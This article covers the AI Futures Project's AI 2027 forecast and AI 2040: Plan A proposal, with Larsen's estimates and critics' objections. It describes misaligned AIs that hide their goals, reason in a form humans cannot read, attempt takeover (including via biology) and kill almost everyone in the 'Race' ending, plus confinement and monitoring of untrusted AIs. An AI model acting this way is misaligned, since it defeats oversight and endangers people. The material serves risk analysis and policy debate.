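The project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues based it on extrapolated trends, feedback from experts, and more than a dozen wargames with hundreds of people. Hundreds of people also reviewed the text before publication. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the draft in a livelier style.

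Each wargame takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that date because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that point, governments may take extreme steps. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few have ended in a third world war.

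Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the scenario and its endings. The project credits them jointly and does not identify which parts Larsen wrote or led. Even the supplement on the goals of AI systems, a topic that fits Larsen's job description, lists only Kokotajlo as its author (*AI Goals Forecast*, 2025).

### The story and its two endings

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AIs that can speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. By 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 as a virtual research company. The copies reason and share memories in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, which makes it hard for human supervisors to check their goals. AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, the US government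 comes to work with the leading companies much as it does with defence contractors, and China stays close behind with a stolen model.

The story splits when OpenBrain's staff find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the "Race" ending, the company continues because it fears China, and its AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the "Slowdown" ending, it goes back to models that reason in readable English and manages to align them, which leaves a small group of executives and officials with enormous power. In both endings, the US government starts taking AI seriously in early 2027, which gives officials about a year by Larsen's measure of takeoff.

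The title is slightly misleading about what the team believed. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to give its best guess on the most important points, and agreed that many of the concrete details were individually unlikely.

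The scenario reached well beyond the AI safety field. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Larsen's own estimates

The project's updates give medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland but not for Larsen. In 2022 his median for AGI was about ten years away. After *AI 2027* came out, he argued in an undated podcast from The Intelligence Horizon, *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*, that superintelligence was highly likely within our lifetimes and plausible within a few years. He was pessimistic about whether people would deal with the risks in time.

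He gave a more exact estimate of the danger in an undated note on biological weapons. Larsen put the probability of an AI takeover at around 70 per cent, the same figure he had given in 2022 for existential catastrophe from AGI. The note asks how much of the total risk would disappear if humanity became completely safe from biological attack. A misaligned AI can try to take over early, or it can wait and let a more capable successor do it. Larsen thought that about a quarter of the risk came from attempts made before AI matches top human experts at virtually everything, and that about a third of those attempts would use biology. This gives

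0.70 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 6 per cent,

which he raised to about 8 per cent to allow for later attempts. He called the numbers rough and expected debate to change them substantially.

The one-quarter figure is the weakest part of this estimate. An AI has reason to strike early only if it cannot trust its successor to share its goals, and one commenter thought that aligning a successor might be fairly easy. Humans might spend 3 per cent of their resources on alignment, while an AI would willingly spend half. Using a broad guess about how much effort alignment needs, the commenter calculated a 60 per cent chance that an AI whose makers had failed to align it could still align its own successor.

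### Objections to the forecast

Most criticism of *AI 2027* concerned its March 2027 date for the superhuman coder, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. One of the team's methods extended scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven realistic machine-learning engineering tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, objected that the shape of the curve came from much older models and made progress look too fast. The reviewer still expected very good coding agents soon, and thought his views were much closer to the team's than to the average person's.

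A blogger called titotal found a deeper problem in June 2025. Another version of the model tracked the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and allowed for the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time D, all the later ones together bring the total to only

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

With a D of four or five months, the model therefore predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length in about four years, however short the tasks it can do today. Much of the forecast came from that assumption and little from the data.

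According to the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project*, the team replied to titotal. It has since acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared of the forecast, and in December 2025 it published a new model. It also distinguishes between what its models produce and what its forecasters believe after making their own adjustments. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasters, since a flaw in one model need not invalidate their conclusions, but it also makes those conclusions harder for others to check.

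MIRI, Larsen's former employer, made the opposite objection. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praised the emphasis on AI that improves itself but called "Race" the only realistic ending. The reviewer considered "Slowdown" an exercise in hope that relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

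| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. The comparison also depends on whether one uses the team's original, flawed graph. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected forecast.

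The team also found that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. This error is more serious because the whole scenario depends on that speedup. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power to slow, so it moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

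The forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them as coding agents improved faster than they expected. By April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) had moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. On 10 November the project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which made 2027 the team's headline expectation again, though that date had looked too early in February. The scenario's most important predictions are about 2027 itself, and nobody can grade those yet.

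### Mentoring and grants

Larsen has also returned to MATS, the programme through which he entered the field, as a mentor. Since 2025 he has given $100,000 to four projects as a regrantor on Manifund, where he decides how to spend a budget that a donor has provided. His largest single grant was $40,000 for *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, in which the researcher Thane Ruthenis is looking for a way to build models of the world that people can read and understand.

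Larsen thought the project was very hard, and his median guess was that it would make no difference. But it would matter a great deal if it worked, it was cheap, and most funders preferred experiments on existing models. He also thought that few people were seriously trying to solve alignment and that Ruthenis seemed to be one of them.

His Manifund profile also lists policy work he would like to fund. In the near term he favours rules that make AI developers more transparent, so that no company can pursue an intelligence explosion in secret. Later, when more people are alarmed, he still wants an international treaty against building superintelligence, and he is looking for researchers who can work out how countries would verify compliance.

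## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence

Since at least 2023, Larsen had wanted governments to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until they knew how to do it safely. On 9 July 2026 he and five colleagues published a detailed plan for such an agreement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario's website lists Larsen first, followed by Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, an intelligence explosion would have produced superintelligence in 2030.

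*AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. The team does not expect governments to carry out the plan, but it does intend the later events as a prediction of what would happen if governments did. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team made it a rule that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it would benefit. The team presented the plan as a scenario because it thinks most AI policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

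The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's podcast interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Even if governments did so, Kokotajlo saw about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### The terms of the deal

The deal bans intelligence explosions because people could lose control of the resulting AIs. Since a misaligned AI may hide its goals, developers cannot count on noticing and fixing each failure. Kokotajlo expects them to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. In the scenario, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability through the early 2030s, then hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Larsen had argued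 in 2022 that delay is most valuable once researchers have AI assistants, and the plan puts most of its delay at that point. The plan depends on getting honest alignment research from AIs that are not yet fully aligned. It relies on confinement and constant monitoring for this, though neither is expected to hold a superintelligence.

While the ceiling rises, most of the improvement comes from more computing power, and regulators restrict new algorithms. Very large versions of today's models can still reason in text that people can read, but more efficient designs might not. Algorithms also leak easily, unlike a warehouse of chips.

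Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, including their algorithms and the records of their training runs. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' conversations would stay private. "Plan A" calls this total research transparency. It weakens the incentive to race, since a company gains little from an algorithm that its rivals can read about at once. It also lets outside experts check what companies tell regulators, and makes it much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into an AI. The drawback is that secret projects can use the published research too. The team's rough guess is that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under this rule, compared with 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed data centres. The team accepts the leak because it considers badly informed regulation a greater danger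 than covert projects.

If the leading companies slow down and publish their methods, others can catch up. Plan A aims for dozens of companies in many countries to reach the frontier, so that no chief executive or president controls the only powerful AIs. This requires the United States and its leading companies to give up their advantage, and the team expects many of them to resist. China is behind, so enforced parity would improve its position, which Alexander gives as one reason it might sign.

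The last part of the deal prepares for its possible collapse. Computing power keeps growing in the scenario, so if the deal broke down in the mid-2030s, the countries would resume the race with far more hardware than they had in 2029. Each country therefore puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. The Center for AI Policy had wanted Washington to be able to shut down dangerous American projects; under this deal, Beijing could do so as well. The threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to deter cheating. If it fails to, carrying out the threat is meant to return both countries to roughly where they started. For that to work, each side has to detect a violation quickly and then be willing to act.

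All of these terms need checks that work even if neither country trusts the other. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced chips, and most existing chips are in large data centres that are hard to hide. The two governments would supervise the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and send inspectors and monitoring equipment to each other's sites. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The ten-year estimate assumes that regulators also slow the discovery of new algorithms, since a secret project could copy whatever legal projects published. Alexander thought the monitoring technology was one or two years from being ready.

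The plan does not simply stop AI for fifty years, partly because of the hidden chips and partly because treaties break down over time. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before they lapsed, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also improve, and a treaty becomes very hard to enforce once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

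### How much time less compute buys

The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) set out what he thought others should study next in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. One of his questions was how much a cut in research compute would slow takeoff. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less compute makes the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. A takeoff that would have lasted one year would instead last about six.

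The team got this figure from a modified version of its own forecasting model. Research compute here covers experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models, and the calculation cuts all three by a factor of ten. Progress at first slows tenfold, because the company can train only a tenth as much. It then partly recovers, because the search for better algorithms slows by less than that. But to reach any given level of ability on a tenth of the hardware, the company needs better algorithms than it would otherwise have needed, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let *a* measure how strongly research depends on computing power, from 0 for no dependence to 1 for full proportion, and let *b* measure how fast improvements get harder to find. The slowdown is then

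N = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b)).

The slowdown is 10^a if improvements never get harder (*b* = 0), and it approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly.

Larsen attributed most of the uncertainty to disagreement about how fast AI software is improving now. The value of *a* is also uncertain, because the team estimated it by polling AI researchers. The model treats all AI progress as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, which would take much longer on a small budget, so a real cut might slow progress somewhat more than estimated. A cut made well before the intelligence explosion might slow it less, because the median slowdown drops to about five when the cut comes two years before AI automates coding. Larsen called this modelling central to judging any policy that slows AI by limiting compute.

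### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, bases an objection on the same arithmetic. If less compute slows takeoff, more compute speeds it up, and Plan A adds a great deal of it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compared the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden towers from which to study it.

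In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson used an earlier or rounder figure than Larsen's, a fivefold change in speed for every tenfold change in compute. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that began after the deal collapsed would run 5² = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040, so one that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the team's central figure of six, it would take about ten days in 2033 and seven hours in 2040. These figures depend on the same factor holding for each further tenfold increase, which is doubtful over such a range, but even a much weaker effect would leave governments very little time.

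A country that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned. By then many more companies and countries would have the hardware to try, and anyone who suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to move first.

Davidson noted that the objection matters less to someone who is very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if computing shortages would have prevented an explosion anyway, and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid. Larsen puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 70 per cent, low enough that a bad deal could still make things much worse.

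"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes destroying the hardware if a country violates the deal. Davidson doubted that governments could detect a violation within days, or destroy the data centres before the cheating country had copied its AI elsewhere and moved troops in to defend them. His greatest doubt was whether they would choose to do it. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, and the same fear would lead China to leave American data centres alone so that the United States spared Chinese ones, whereas the plan needs China to be willing to attack. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the Americans could soon rebuild, and by the 2030s that would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson calculated that China could lose ground by doing so, because the chips each country keeps in protected storage would leave it with about a tenth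 of America's computing power, down from about half under the deal.

He suggested programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also give AIs the power to start something close to a war, years before Plan A treats them as trustworthy enough for that authority.

Davidson preferred to start instead by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the resulting models may reason in ways people cannot read. But governments can add hardware later if they need it, and would find it very hard to give up a large stock they already had. This is a strong argument for his order because so much about verification is still unknown. Davidson was still sympathetic to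 Plan A as a whole and unsure which version was safer.

Larsen responded by inviting someone to write Davidson's version. He said that a Plan A that limited compute rather than algorithms would address the concern and might be easier to enforce than the published plan. This was a considerable concession one day after the launch, because the growth in compute makes the destruction clause necessary. He did not answer Davidson's doubts about whether a government would carry out the threat, but he asked for more research on how often international agreements break down.

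### Ngo's "Selective optimism"

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had consulted part-time on the scenario. The AI Futures Project paid him to write up his remaining disagreements, and he published them as "Selective optimism" without the team's review.

Ngo objected that the scenario mixes what the team wants with what it thinks is feasible, and that readers cannot tell which is which. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people hand power to AIs in 2040. Ngo thought most people could not understand such a change, let alone consent to it, in two years. He also doubted that anyone wanted the pace of the supposed slowdown, in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. He had advised the team to remove every date after the deal. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and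 Alexander wrote that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it. But the title gives people a date to remember, as *AI 2027* did.

His second criticism was that the scenario treats a race between the United States and China as the natural course of events. He expected advanced AI to cause so much trouble inside both countries that their leaders would become cautious on their own. American politicians would fear that the other party would use it, and Chinese leaders would fear losing control of the population. He thought a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of regulation that each country already had, and that a deal imposed from above could help a government tighten control over its own people. He also worried that safety advocates who describe a race as inevitable help bring it about.

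Ngo thought *Plan A* underrated these points because the team expected such a sudden takeoff. Measured AI abilities had grown much faster than AI's effects on the world, and he saw no reason for that gap to close abruptly. He expected that over 10 to 20 years, control of AI would become about as important as control of the American or Chinese military. Kokotajlo denied that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his forecasting record, to AI company revenues that had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and to the use of AI in AI research, which he considered its most important real-world effect. Much of the disagreement about politics follows from this disagreement about speed. Domestic rules have time to develop and spread if the change takes 20 years, but probably not if it takes one.

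Other critics focused on who would make the decisions. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier thought the plan would let an elite decide which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team answered that the deal creates no world regulator. American and Chinese officials would agree to ban only the most dangerous lines of research, and the public could see their evidence. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* made the opposite complaint, that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The replies are consistent, but they leave the hardest disputes for rival governments to negotiate.

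### Larsen's list of rival plans

In a post on 10 July, Larsen named four alternatives that he thought might compete with Plan A, and he wanted people to develop each into a full scenario.

The first is an indefinite halt to frontier AI, lasting at least several years. Its supporters disagree about whether it should end with, for example, progress in alignment, working lie detectors or more intelligent humans. A halt that also dismantled the chip industry would leave much less hardware available for rapid AI progress. But one of the scenario's authors worried that a secret project would then matter far more, because no legal AI would be advanced enough to match it.

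Larsen also wanted scenarios for treaties, modelled on arms reduction, that limit each country's stock or supply of AI chips, and for a single international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Governments would keep all other projects well behind the joint one. That would remove much of the pressure to race, but it would put the most powerful AI in one institution, which Plan A tries hard to avoid.

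The remaining option, domestic regulation first, is close to what Ngo suggested. The United States would regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and would seek a treaty later if other countries did not follow. The team moved towards this idea over the summer. By late July Kokotajlo favoured it too, arguing that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. On 5 August Larsen and four co-authors published *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project paper with tentative proposals for American rules. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

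Larsen listed many smaller gaps in the plan. Governments must eventually agree on whether they can prevent theft of model weights, and he did not know how soon they could tell. The scenario limits how persuasive AIs may be, but nobody has defined the difference between helping people learn and talking them into something. He wanted to know how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal, and whether an easier version, such as one that shows research only to inspectors, would keep most of the benefits. He admitted the team knew much more about AI than about politics, and said it was considering substantial prizes for useful work on these questions.

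US policy in December 2026 relies on voluntary commitments by companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the September agreement behind this policy covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Plan A would need binding limits on what those companies may build, and a way to check that China was keeping to the same limits.
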